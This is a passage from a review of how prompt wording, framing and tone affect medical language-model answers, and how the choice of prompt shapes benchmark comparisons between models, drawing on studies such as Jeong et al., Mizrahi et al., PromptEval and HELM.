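4. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read each answer and recorded whether the treatment made the outcome higher, lower or no different, or whether the answer left this uncertain.
5. The team counted how often the two answers in a pair agreed. For comparison, they also asked the positive question twice and counted how often those two answers agreed.

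The table shows how often the two answers agreed:

| Questions | Same question twice | Positive and negative versions | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 11,776 | 76.2% | 72.0% | 4.2 |
| Single questions | 75.4% | 72.4% | 3.0 |
| Four-message conversations | 78.4% | 70.7% | 7.7 |

Agreement fell in all eight models when the framing was reversed, so the effect is very unlikely to be luck, even though the statistical test treated some 94,000 comparisons from 368 reviews as independent. But the effect is small compared with the variation between answers to the same question, which disagreed 23.8% of the time even when based on the same evidence. Reversing the framing raised that to 28.0%, so it accounts for only about 15% of the disagreements. Many of the disagreements may also be mild, because "no different" against "uncertain" counts as much as "higher" against "lower".

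The conversations started with a question about effectiveness. The user then reported a friend's experience and online testimonials, asked the model to confirm that getting (or avoiding) the treatment was the right conclusion, and finally thanked it for its advice. The user's messages were the same whatever the model replied, so a model that advised against a treatment could still be thanked for recommending it. This makes the test a fairly extreme simulation of an insistent user. The gap between the framings generally grew from message to message, though GPT-5.1 and one HuatuoGPT model appeared to be exceptions.

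Some of the paired questions are also not quite equivalent. For example, one is about studies showing that caffeine is good for asthma, and the other is about studies showing that it is harmful. However, the largest effect came from the pair "How effective is X for Y?" and "How ineffective is X for Y?", which do ask about the same thing, although few patients would type the second. The test measured only consistency, not which framing led to more correct answers.

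Opinions stated in a prompt can also make a model less accurate. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* reports that GPT-4o coped well with missing facts but lost accuracy when a prompt presented an outside opinion assertively, and the paper recommends hedged wording. Yun and colleagues also cite a 2025 test by Zhu and colleagues in which leading models corrected false assumptions in questions about cancer less than half of the time. This failure may be more serious for patients, because someone who holds a false belief has no reason to ask the question with the opposite assumption.

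### Lay words, typing errors and tone

Everyday vocabulary did not make framing effects worse. Yun and colleagues rewrote the treatments and conditions at about the reading level of a ten-year-old, changing "uterine carcinosarcoma" to "womb cancer", for example, and had people, including a physician, check the results. For two simple question types, agreement between the positive and negative versions was 71.9% in plain language and 71.5% in technical language. But the models were given the same trial summaries in both cases. A chatbot that has to search for its own evidence may find different documents when asked a lay question. Yun and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4 with a search tool fully backed up its answers to only 30% of the public's questions.

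In contrast, *Clinical prompts reshape LLM accuracy in otolaryngology* (Yesil, 2026), published in *Otolaryngology*, reports that prompts written as a patient would put them scored lower than prompts in formal medical terms. The differences were statistically significant for medical history, symptoms and the main diagnosis. The study used the records of 80 consecutive outpatients at two university hospitals and 40 published case reports, all about ear, nose and throat problems. ChatGPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered both kinds of prompt, and two specialists graded the replies.

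Yesil writes that lay descriptions "slash" accuracy but gives no figure for the drop. The accuracy figures in the summary, 54.6% on moderately complex cases and 28.7% on complex ones, compare levels of difficulty, not styles of prompt. It is also unclear whether the patient-style prompts contained the same facts as the medical ones. If they left out examination findings, the drop is weak evidence about the effect of vocabulary. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision-making* used the same grading scale to compare ChatGPT 5.0 and Gemini 3.0 on ear cases, with real patient data that included hearing tests. The models got full marks for diagnosis in 72% and 82% of cases, respectively. These scores aren't directly comparable with Yesil's because the cases and graders were different, but few patients could include hearing test results in a prompt.

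Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, kept the medical facts fixed and changed only the wording and formatting of patients' messages. They used 61 cancer cases, each with a patient's question, and 147 health questions from Reddit. They altered each message in nine separate ways, such as adding typing errors or extra spaces, switching to capitals, swapping the patient's gender, and making the tone more uncertain or more "colourful" (dramatic). GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and the medical model Palmyra-Med replied to every version three times. Llama 3 8B, the smaller Llama model, labelled all the replies, including its own, by whether they told the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or get a test or other resource.

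Like Yun and colleagues, they subtracted the change that occurs when a model answers the same message again. The table shows what was left for the advice on managing at home:

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Changed towards less care | Wrongly changed towards less care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful tone | 12.9% | 6.5% | 5.9% |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Gender swapped | 7.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% |
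| Typing errors | 7.0% | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| Extra spaces | 6.4% | 3.6% | 3.1% |
| All lower case | 6.0% | 5.2% | 4.6% |
| All capitals | 5.4% | 3.6% | 2.9% |

The last column can exceed the one before it because it covers only the messages for which the team had a clinician's verdict. All nine changes made the advice less stable, and the most worrying part is the shift towards less care. Typing in lower case should not make a model more likely to advise a sick person to stay at home. Kopka and Feufel saw models err mostly towards too much urgency, so some shift towards less care might be an improvement, but the last column counts only patients who clinicians said needed more care.

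The figure most often quoted from this work, a shift of 7% to 9%, applies only to advice on managing at home. Advice on seeing a clinician shifted by 1% to 5%, and total accuracy on these messages did not change. The two largest effects came from messages whose tone Llama 3 8B had changed. The colourful versions were about 10% to 15% longer than the originals, so this small model may have altered some of the medical content along with the style.

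Women fared worse than men in several comparisons. For example, extra spaces led to about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones. The team had removed conditions specific to one sex, so the difference had no obvious medical reason. Similar gaps appeared when the researchers deleted all signs of gender and grouped the patients by the gender the model predicted.

Gourabathina and colleagues also tested 1,333 exam-style and skin disease cases, some as simulated conversations, and report that diagnostic accuracy fell by about 7%. This result is harder to accept because capitals, lower case, typing errors, extra spaces and a swapped gender all lowered accuracy by a similar amount, between 5% and 9%, whether the model saw a conversation or the original case description. If the wording were responsible, some changes should matter much more than others. A difference in how the software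 handled the altered cases would produce a uniform drop like this, although the paper contains no direct evidence of one.

If doctors also give different advice to patients who sound dramatic, the same behavior in a model is not a failure of prompting. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) sets out to compare clinicians and models by showing both groups case descriptions with altered gender, style and format. Results from models alone show that models are inconsistent, but not that they are more easily swayed than people.

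### Physicians with GPT-4

Physicians know which facts matter and can describe them in medical terms, so they should avoid many of these problems. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources, and the other half had only their usual resources. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each one, chose the most likely, and proposed up to three next steps. Graders marked the answers without knowing which group each physician was in.

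| Who answered | Median score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with usual resources | 74% |
| Physicians with GPT-4 as well | 76% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% |

The estimated benefit to physicians of using GPT-4 was 2 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 4 to a gain of 8. GPT-4 alone scored an estimated 16 points higher than physicians without it, but the interval is wide, from 2 to 30, because the model answered only six cases, three times each.

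The researchers developed the prompt for the model-alone condition over several rounds, using published advice on prompt design, and a researcher entered it with the full text of each case. The physicians received no training in prompting, and 29 of the 50 had used ChatGPT less than once a month or never. The study therefore compared an engineered prompt containing the full case with whatever the physicians chose to type.

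Goh and colleagues suggest that prompting may explain the gap but did not test this, although the trial is often cited as evidence for it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* lists three possible explanations, all still hypotheses: poor prompts, physicians sticking to their first idea, and physicians rejecting correct suggestions that contradicted it. Physicians who used chatbots more than once a month gained 5 points from GPT-4, while those who used them less often lost half a point. We would expect this if prompting skill mattered, but the interval for the more frequent users runs from −7 to 16.

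The scoring may also explain part of the gap. Empty boxes on the answer form earned no points, and a model can fill in every box in seconds, while physicians had an hour for several cases. GPT-4 may have earned points for thoroughness that the physicians could also have earned with more time. The model's score of 92% when working alone also depended on clinicians having already interviewed the patients and chosen what to record.

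A second trial with a similar design had a different result. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians answered open-ended questions about how to manage five patients, and those with GPT-4 scored about 6 points higher than those without it. These physicians also used ordinary ChatGPT, so physicians can sometimes benefit from the model without training in prompting. Perhaps the model's suggestions are easier to use when a question has no single right answer, because the physician can add them without giving up a diagnosis.

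### What a better prompt can repair

Users can add missing facts to a prompt only if they have them and know that they matter. The man with painful urination could add that he has no fever, but he can't add a urine culture. Knowing what to mention takes medical knowledge, and Berghea, Berghea and colleagues (2025), in *In the search for the perfect prompt in medical AI queries*, note that most patients lack it, especially when they are anxious. The reminder in the screening study helped because it told people what to ask for, which doesn't require facts about the patient. Developers can do more than users here by writing standing instructions that make the chatbot ask for missing details before it answers. None of the studies above measured how much this would help.

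Leading wording is the easiest problem to fix with a prompt. A user can ask a neutral question and leave out the friend's opinion, or software can rewrite the question before it reaches the model. The gain is limited, at least when the prompt already contains evidence. In the framing study, perfectly neutral wording would remove about 4 of the 28 points of disagreement. The other 24 appear even when a model answers the same question twice, and asking several times and taking the most frequent answer, as Medprompt does, works better for those.

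Rewording the question does little to help when the reader rejects or overlooks a good answer. Yun and colleagues attribute the public's poor results in Bean and colleagues' study to vague or incomplete questions, but the transcripts suggest that at least half of the loss came after the model had named a relevant condition. Preventing that loss would require changing the reply, for instance by giving one clear recommendation first, with the reason for preferring it. *From Tool to Teammate* takes this approach with physicians. Its designers wrote standing instructions for a custom version of GPT-4 to support joint work on a diagnosis, so the physicians did not have to write an elaborate prompt.

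Some errors come from the models themselves. Given the full scenario, the models in Bean and colleagues' study chose the right level of care only 56.3% of the time. A participant who passed on every fact and followed the advice exactly would still have been wrong about 44% of the time.

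## Comparing models when each responds to its own prompt

A hospital choosing a chatbot for patients will probably start from published rankings, but those rankings also depend on prompts. In the Stanford tests, Aali and colleagues found that the order of models changed on several benchmarks when each model got the prompt that worked best for it. Anyone who ranks models therefore needs a rule for choosing each model's prompt, and different rules can produce different winners from the same results.

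### Four rules, two winners

Let *s*(*m*, *p*) be the accuracy of model *m* under prompt *p*. The gap between models A and B is then

Δ(*p*) = *s*(A, *p*) − *s*(B, *p*)

If a better prompt raised every model's score by the same amount, the gap between two models would be the same for every prompt. Suppose model C scores 60%, 70% and 80% under three prompts, and model D scores 58%, 68% and 78%. Both scores depend heavily on the prompt, but C leads by 2 points each time. The choice of prompt distorts the comparison only when it helps one model more than the other, so the important measure is how much the gap varies across prompts.

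Evaluators can choose among at least four rules:

- Fixed prompt: every model gets the same prompt *p*₀, and the evaluator compares *s*(A, *p*₀) with *s*(B, *p*₀).
- Best prompt: the evaluator tries a set of prompts on each model, keeps the one that scores highest on validation questions, and reports that prompt's score on separate test questions.
- Average: the evaluator reports each model's mean score over the whole set of prompts.
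- Worst prompt: the evaluator reports each model's lowest score over the set.

Here is how the rules play out on some invented scores:

| | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 70% | 72% | B by 2 points |
| Prompt 2 | 80% | 75% | A by 5 |
| Prompt 3 | 60% | 71% | B by 11 |
| Best prompt | 80% | 75% | A by 5 |
| Average | 70.0% | 72.7% | B by 2.7 |
| Worst prompt | 60% | 71% | B by 11 |

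Under a fixed prompt, either model can win, depending on which prompt the evaluator happened to write.

Which score to compare depends on who will write the prompts. A company that builds a model into its software writes one prompt and can test it first, so the best-prompt score is relevant. Members of the public type whatever comes to mind, so the average or worst score is a better guide to what they will get.

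Each rule also has a weakness. Adding more prompts can lower the worst score but never raise it, so one absurd wording can decide the result. The average depends on which wordings are in the set and how realistic they are. The best-prompt rule depends on the search finding the right prompt. If A's validation questions favoured prompt 1, A would score 70%, below B's 75%.

### Medical models against the models they came from

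Developers often make a "medical" model by training a general open model further on medical text, and they usually report that this raised its scores. Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2025), in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, tested this claim on ten medical language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They compared each one with the general model it came from, so medical training was the only difference within a pair.

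The tests covered 13 sets of medical knowledge questions (two versions of MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and nine MMLU subjects) and 8 sets based on clinical notes. For tests with solved examples in the prompt, the search for each model's prompt went like this:

1. The software generates ten prompt formats at random. They have the same meaning but differ in details such as the heading before the question, capital letters, punctuation and the brackets around the option letters. A default format written by hand makes eleven.
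2. It draws ten different sets of three solved examples from the training questions.
3. It runs all 110 combinations of format and examples on up to 500 validation questions.
4. It keeps the combination with the highest accuracy, for that model and that question set only.
5. It runs the chosen combination on the test questions.

If a medical model's developers had recommended a format, the team kept it and searched only over the examples. For zero-shot prompts, which contain no examples, the team searched only over the formats. Each trial took 5 to 15 minutes, with four graphics cards for the largest models. Running 110 trials one after another would take 9 to 28 hours for one model on one question set.

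The best formats for different models could differ in trivial ways. On the clinical knowledge part of MMLU, the best format for the medical model Clinical-Camel-70B put asterisks around the word "Question" and an equals sign after it. The best format for Llama 2 70B, the model Clinical-Camel came from, used the same instruction but put hash signs before the word and a colon after it.

Jeong and colleagues then used a bootstrap test to separate real differences from luck. The software draws questions at random from the test set, putting each one back after drawing it, until it has a new set of the same size. It subtracts the other model's accuracy on this set from the medical model's and repeats the process 10,000 times. The medical model wins if the middle 95% of the differences are all above zero and loses if they are all below zero. Otherwise the two tie.

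| Test | Comparisons | Medical model won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge, zero-shot | 89 | 8 (9.0%) | 50 (56.2%) | 31 (34.8%) |
| Medical knowledge, three examples | 89 | 11 (12.4%) | 44 (49.4%) | 34 (38.2%) |
| Clinical notes, zero-shot | 75 | 21 (28.0%) | 27 (36.0%) | 27 (36.0%) |
| Clinical notes, three examples | 30 | 8 (26.7%) | 5 (16.7%) | 17 (56.7%) |

The knowledge results cover seven of the ten medical models because the other three had already been trained on those question sets. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

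Two tied models may still differ in ability, because nine of the 13 knowledge sets are MMLU subjects with only 100 to 310 test questions, too few to detect a gain of a few points. The medical models lost 31 of the 89 comparisons, whereas chance would produce only about two losses and two wins if no medical model differed from its parent.

Many of those losses seem to come from answers the software couldn't read. In the main tests, the models replied freely, and the software marked a reply wrong if it matched no option or more than one. When the team forced the models to pick a letter, the zero-shot losses on knowledge questions fell from 31 to 13 and the wins rose from 8 to 15. Medical training may have made some models worse at following the format without making them worse at medicine.

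The search was also weak for the nine MMLU subjects, which have only 11 to 33 validation questions each. Choosing the best of 110 combinations on 11 questions is not much better than choosing at random, so the prompt selected for these subjects may not be the model's best. This adds noise to both sides of the comparison and doesn't obviously favour either.

Medical training did help in one setting, when the team trained both models in each pair further on MedMCQA, PubMedQA and the two versions of MedQA. The team left out the MMLU subjects because each has only five training questions. After this training, the medical models won 53.8% of the comparisons and lost none, with an average gain of 1.6 points.

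### Tuning the prompt for one side only

Developers of a new model often refine a prompt on it and then use the same prompt for the older model they compare it with. Jeong and colleagues imitated this by choosing a prompt to suit only the medical model and using it for both models.

The effect is clearest in the comparison between Clinical-Camel-70B and Llama 2 70B. With three examples and a separate prompt for each model, Clinical-Camel won on none of 11 knowledge sets and lost on four. When both models used Clinical-Camel's prompt, it won on six and lost on none. Clinical-Camel's prompt was the same in both tests, so the change came entirely from giving Llama 2 a prompt that suited another model.

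Many papers also compare raw scores without a statistical test, so any lead counts as a win. With the one-sided prompt and no test, the medical models' zero-shot win rate rose from 9.0% (8 wins) to 74.2% (66 wins) on knowledge questions and from 28.0% to 60.0% on clinical notes. Some of that rise is automatic, because without a test there are almost no ties. If the 50 ties on knowledge questions had split evenly, the win rate there would have been about 37%. The one-sided prompt probably accounts for most of the remaining rise.

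Jeong and colleagues reviewed the nine papers that introduced the medical models in their study, including two models that read images. Six papers compared the new model with its parent model, two partly allowed for prompt sensitivity, and none tested for statistical significance.

Warner and colleagues are more positive about newer medical models. In their *Medmarks* tests, MedGemma 27B had an average win rate of 0.502 against the other models, compared with 0.461 for its parent, Gemma 3 27B. The 4-billion-parameter MedGemma also had a higher win rate than its parent, 0.378 to 0.321. Both models in each pair got the same prompt, which wasn't tuned for either. This avoids the one-sided tuning that Jeong and colleagues warn about, but it doesn't show whether Gemma would close the gap with a prompt of its own. Both studies can be right, since MedGemma is newer and its developers trained it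 differently. A third gain that Warner and colleagues report is doubtful, because the text gives win rates of 0.552 for AntAngelMed and 0.517 for its parent, while a table in the same paper lists 0.489 and 0.487.

### Testing many prompts at once

Other researchers have tried to drop the single prompt. Their experiments mostly use general or linguistic tasks, but the method would work for medical questions too.

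Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, describe an early result from Sclar and colleagues (2023). Small changes in prompt format shifted the accuracy of some open models by as much as 76 points, and a format's success with one model only weakly predicted its success with another. Sclar and colleagues proposed reporting the spread between a model's best and worst scores. Jeong and colleagues based their random formats on that work.

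Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, measured how often such changes reorder models. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite the instructions for 25 tasks, checked the results by hand, and kept about 200 wordings per task. They ran up to 16 open models on each wording. When one task's instruction was "Write a word that excludes the letter", followed by a letter, Flan-T5 Large scored 54% and the bigger Flan-T5 XL scored 19%. When "lacks" replaced "excludes", Large scored 12% and XL scored 81%. The scores suggest that this task has only 26 distinct questions, one per letter, but the swings are too big to be luck.

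To measure how well the wordings agreed on the order of the models, they used Kendall's *W*:

*W* = 12 × Σ(*R*ᵢ − *R̄*)² / (*m*²(*n*³ − *n*))

Here *m* is the number of prompts, *n* is the number of models, *R*ᵢ is the sum of model *i*'s ranks over all the prompts and *R̄* is the average of those sums. *W* is 1 if the models rank in the same order on every prompt and close to 0 if the orders are unrelated. In the invented example, A ranks second, first and second, so its ranks add up to 5, and B's add up to 4. The average is 4.5, so *W* is 12 × 0.5 / (9 × 6), or 0.11.

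On ten simple word tasks, *W* was between 0.27 and 0.54. On 15 harder reasoning tasks it was between 0.63 and 0.87, and only two of these reached what the team classes as strong agreement. The team also reports that 15 of the 25 tasks had a pair of wordings that ranked the models in mostly opposite orders. This is less alarming than it sounds, because 200 wordings make about 20,000 pairs, and a task is counted if just one pair does this.

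Like the four rules above, their proposals depend on the user. A developer building one application should look at a model's best score, checked on new questions, while a company releasing a general model should report the average. The two can be far apart. On a rhyming task, Vicuna 13B scored 74% with its best wording and 15% on average. For a platform that handles many tasks, they suggest a combined score:

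best × (1 − (best − average))

In the invented example, this gives A a score of 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 and B a score of 0.75 × 0.977 = 0.73, so B wins narrowly. The formula penalises a model for a large gap between its best and average scores, but the size of the penalty is a choice that the data cannot determine.

The main obstacle is cost. Running 100 wordings on the 1,273 MedQA questions takes 127,300 calls per model. One pass through the questions cost roughly $100 with o1-preview, so 100 passes would cost about $10,000.

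Polo and colleagues' method, PromptEval, cuts this cost by running only a small sample of the combinations:

1. The software picks pairs of prompt and question so that each prompt, and each question, appears about equally often.
2. It runs the model on those pairs and records whether each answer is right.
3. It fits a formula from educational testing, in which the probability of a right answer is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)). The number θ describes how well the prompt works and β how hard the question is.
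4. It uses the formula to estimate the results for the pairs it didn't run.
5. It combines the real and estimated results into a score for every prompt.

For example, a prompt with θ = 1 has a 73% chance of success on a question with β = 0 and a 50% chance on one with β = 1. On MMLU, the method estimated the range of scores across 100 prompts using only as many model calls as it takes to run two prompts on every question. On MedQA, that would be 2,546 calls, or about 25 questions for each of the 100 prompts.

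The formula gives each prompt a single number, so it can't represent a prompt that helps on calculation questions but hurts on recall questions. It may still estimate the averages well, because every prompt gets a balanced sample of questions.

PromptEval produces a range of scores for a model. Polo and colleagues suggest reading the median as typical performance, the score that only 5% of prompts beat as roughly what an expert prompt engineer could reach, and the score that 95% of prompts beat as what a user with no such skill might get. The last two scores are more stable than the best and worst scores because one unusual wording hardly changes them.

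### How much of the variation is misreading

Some of these swings may come from errors in the marking. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. They marked the answers first with the usual automatic rules and then with another language model that judged whether each reply meant the same as the correct answer.

On a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under the usual rule, which compared the probabilities of the options. With the judge, the standard deviation fell from 28 points to half a point. (The paper gives the remaining range as 17 points, which is impossible with that deviation, so the intended figure is probably 1.7.) For four open models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

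On mathematics problems, carefully written rules gave rankings as stable as a language-model judge's, so the judge isn't essential if the rules can recognise every correct form of an answer.

The result is weaker on hard questions. On GPQA, the graduate-level science set, the rank correlation among the same four models rose from 0.15 to only 0.50. Human markers checked Gemma 2's answers to 50 GPQA questions under 12 templates and found that, for 48% of the questions, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others. Better marking removes the largest swings, but the ranking of models with similar scores on hard questions can still depend on the prompt. Mizrahi and colleagues marked most of their tasks by exact matching, so their figures probably overstate the problem.

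### The case for one plain prompt

Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) give the best-known defence of the fixed prompt in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM). They tested 30 models with the same five solved examples in every prompt wherever they fitted. They reasoned that HELM evaluates models, not systems built for one task, so all models should be prompted in the same way. They also wanted to push developers towards models that respond well to ordinary language and don't need "model-specific incantations".

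Before HELM, developers had tested the average model on only 17.9% of HELM's core tasks, and some well-known models had no test in common. HELM raised the share to 96.0%. Running the full evaluation once cost $38,001 for the commercial models and took about 19,500 hours of graphics-card time for the open ones. Testing 100 wordings would have cost about $3.8 million for the commercial models alone.

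Liang and colleagues note that a model that does badly in their tests may do well with other prompts, and that more sophisticated prompting could change their findings. In their own experiments, after one change of format, an early Anthropic model scored 67.3% on a question-answering task, while the open model BLOOM fell from about 60% to 8.5%.

That makes it hard to treat a plain prompt as neutral. Any single prompt favours the models whose training matches it. A plain prompt that doesn't ask for reasoning also favours models that reason anyway, as the Stanford tests showed with o3 Mini. The official wording of a public benchmark may not be neutral either. Mizrahi and colleagues found that OpenAI's models scored higher with the original instructions than with the average rewording in 72.5% of cases, perhaps because the models had seen the originals in training.

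Liang and colleagues want developers to build models that cope with ordinary language. That goal is a reason to use more than one prompt, because a model can do well on one plain prompt and badly on another, and a benchmark with one prompt can't detect this. The natural test is the average score over many ordinary wordings.

Tuning a prompt for each model, however, lets a team search harder for a good prompt for its own model than for its rivals, and readers can't easily check whether it did. Each new model also needs its own search before it can join the ranking. For a public leaderboard with dozens of models, averaging scores over a small set of plainly worded prompts seems a better compromise than using a single prompt or running a full search for each model.

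### What benchmark suites and guidelines ask for

The large medical suites still use one prompt per benchmark. MedHELM, which Stanford CRFM describes in a 2025 preprint, gave nine models the same standard template on each of 35 benchmarks. Its main figure is the win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons in which a model scores at least as high as the other, so a lead of one question counts as much as a lead of 20 points.

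DeepSeek R1 had the highest win rate, 0.66, followed by o3-mini with 0.64. Each model had 280 comparisons (8 rivals on each of 35 benchmarks), so the difference is about six comparisons. But o3-mini had the higher average score, 0.77 to DeepSeek R1's 0.75. The order of the top two therefore depends on which measure is used, even when the prompts stay the same.

For each benchmark in *Medmarks*, Warner and colleagues used the original prompt if there was one, otherwise a standard prompt from HELM or a similar library, and wrote their own only if neither existed. Where the prompt didn't specify an output format, they added an instruction to think step by step and give the answer in a set form. Every model got the same prompt. Using the original wording makes scores easier to compare with earlier papers, but it means some prompts ask for reasoning and others don't.

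*HealMed* (2026), a multilingual suite, tells every model that it is a medical expert and instructs it to output only the letter of the answer. Its rankings probably favour models with built-in reasoning for the same reason the Stanford baseline did.

Readers can judge such choices only if authors publish their prompts, and many don't. Mizrahi and colleagues point out that the reports introducing GPT-4, Gemini and the first LLaMA did not disclose the instructions behind their scores. Two guidelines from 2025 try to improve disclosure in medical studies. TRIPOD-LLM, which covers healthcare research with language models, asks authors to explain how they designed and selected their prompts and what data they used to develop them. CHART, which covers studies of chatbots that give health advice, asks authors to report their prompts and how they arrived at them. Because both guidelines are about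 disclosure, a study could fully follow either one and still run one badly chosen prompt on every model, though a careful reader could then spot the problem.

### Reading a claim that one model beats another

Suppose a company announces that, with the same prompt, its new medical model scores 84% on MedQA and a well-known general model scores 82%.

The first question is where the prompt came from. If the company refined it on its own model, the general model's 82% may be well below what it can score, as with Llama 2 and Clinical-Camel. A fair test would allow the same number of attempts to find a good prompt for each model, using a few hundred validation questions that are not in the test.

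The next thing to check is how the software read the replies. If the company reports how many of each model's replies the software couldn't read, and the numbers are small and similar, the 2-point difference probably doesn't come from formatting. If the company doesn't report this, a useful check is a result from a test where the models had to pick a letter or a judge read the replies.

The lead also has to be larger than luck could easily produce. A two-point lead on MedQA is about 25 questions. If there are 100 questions that exactly one of the two models got right, a lead of that size is unlikely to be luck, but if there are 200, it could be. The paper should therefore also report how many questions exactly one model got right.

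The next step is to check whether the lead holds when the prompts are reworded. Testing five plain rewordings takes five times as many model calls as testing one, which is still a small number for a set the size of MedQA. A 2-point lead that appears under all five is better evidence than a 6-point lead under one.

The prompts in the test should resemble those used in practice. A hospital that will write and test its own prompt should care most about each model's score with its best prompt, and should rerun the comparison on its own cases. For a symptom checker open to the public, the better choice may be a model that scores 2 points lower on average but rarely does much worse when a prompt is worded unusually.

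## Whether clinical use requires prompt engineering

A hospital that has chosen a model still needs someone to write its prompts. Since 2023, many authors in medical journals have argued that clinicians themselves should learn prompt engineering, the design and gradual improvement of prompts.

### The tutorials

In *Prompt Engineering as an Important Emerging Skill for Medical Professionals*, Meskó (2023) calls prompt engineering an "essential emerging skill" and wants medical schools to teach it. He advises users to be specific, give the context, assign the chatbot a role, ask open questions and revise the prompt after each reply. He illustrates most of these tips but doesn't measure whether any of them makes answers more accurate. One example replaces "Tell me about heart disease" with a question about the most common risk factors for coronary artery disease. The answer is more focused,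 as expected, because the new prompt asks for something different.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering in Clinical Practice*, go further and describe seven techniques, including few-shot examples, step-by-step reasoning and ensembling. They argue that minor changes in wording can markedly change a model's output, but they have no measurements of their own either. Their improved prompts mostly add facts that would also help a colleague give a better answer. For example, "What are the treatment options for diabetes?" becomes a question about a 50-year-old man with heart disease and stage 3 kidney disease who can't tolerate metformin.

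A 2026 article for surgeons, *Prompt engineering in medical education*, still makes this claim, describing prompting as the "digital stethoscope" of the modern era.

The main numbers behind the claim come from a systematic review at the Mayo Clinic. In *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models*, Patel, Khand and colleagues (2026) conclude that small changes to a prompt "routinely shifted accuracy by 5 to 15 percentage points". But they selected their 35 studies for using fine-tuning or retrieval, not to assess prompting. In retrieval, software finds relevant passages in trusted documents and adds them to the prompt. The reviewers judged 25 of the 35 studies to be at high risk of bias.

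Not all of their own examples fall within the range. A new template for diagnosing rare diseases raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 40% to 43%. In another study, a small model's score for detecting surgical complications more than doubled, but the researchers had added a reasoning field, required structured output and asked about one complication at a time, so the gain has at least three possible sources.

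### One sentence about being a dentist

In its most striking example, the review reports that a short expert-role instruction raised accuracy on dental questions from 83.6% to 90.0% across seven leading models. The original study, *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Large Language Models for Infective Endocarditis Prophylaxis* (Rewthamrongsris, Thongchotchat and colleagues, 2025), tested ten models on 28 true/false questions about giving antibiotics before dental work to prevent a dangerous heart infection. Software supplied passages from the relevant American guideline with each question. Every model answered the set five times with the instruction "You are an experienced dentist" and five times without it.

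| Model | Without role | With role | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 beta | 74.3% | 90.0% | +15.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 69.3% | 79.3% | +10.0 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 80.0% | 88.6% | +8.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.9% | 70.0% | +7.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.6% | 75.7% | +7.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 62.1% | 67.9% | +5.8 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% | 84.3% | +5.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.1% | 47.1% | +5.0 |
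| DeepSeek Reasoner | 83.6% | 85.0% | +1.4 |
| o3-mini | 81.4% | 79.3% | −2.1 |
| Average | 70.3% | 76.7% | +6.4 |

The review's two figures come from different models. DeepSeek Reasoner scored 83.6% without the role, and Grok 3 scored 90.0% with it. By coincidence, the average gain over all ten models is also 6.4 points, so the review's estimate of the effect is about right even though its comparison is wrong.

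That gain is less than two questions out of 28. Rewthamrongsris and colleagues report that it was not statistically significant, but their test may have been unable to detect it. If they compared each model's five runs with the role against its five runs without it, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0625, which is above the usual 0.05 cutoff. Nine of the ten models improved, which doesn't look like pure luck on these questions, but it is much less certain that the gain would appear on other dental questions.

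The marking may also have contributed to the higher score, because replies that expressed uncertainty or declined to answer counted as wrong. A role that makes a model more willing to commit to an answer could therefore raise its score without improving its understanding of the guideline.

A second dental study found no reliable gain from giving the model an expert role. In *How Reliably Do Large Language Models Reproduce Vital Pulp Therapy Guidelines?*, Güngör Us, Şahin Mantı and Kaya Mumcu (2026) put 26 yes/no questions to GPT-5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model answered each question 36 times, half of them after the instruction "You are an experienced endodontist" (a root canal specialist). The role seemed to help DeepSeek and hurt Gemini, but neither change was significant. It also changed the type of mistake these two models made. With the role, DeepSeek never wrongly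 rejected a guideline rule, while Gemini did so more often. This error could lead a dentist to choose more invasive treatment than the tooth needs. An expert role did not help on the eye questions described earlier either.

### Gains without a baseline

Much of the older research can't show whether prompt engineering works because it doesn't compare prompting with a suitable baseline. *Prompt Engineering Paradigms for Medical Applications* (Zaghir, Naguib and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 114 studies, of which 78 used hand-written prompts. Of those 78, 48 (61%) did not compare prompting with any other approach, such as a model trained for the task, an older statistical method or a human.

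The 61% is not the share of studies that never tried a plain prompt, which is a separate problem. Suppose an engineered prompt sorts clinic letters with 85% accuracy. The engineering added one point if a plain prompt gets 84%, and 25 points if a plain prompt gets 60%. The 85% alone doesn't show whether engineering raised or lowered accuracy, or by how much. If a simple program trained on old letters gets 88%, the hospital would do better with that program than with a prompted model, however large the gain from engineering.

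Among the 30 studies that had an outside baseline, the prompted model did better than the baseline in 13, worse in 13 and about the same in 4. None of the 13 papers from clinical journals had such a baseline.

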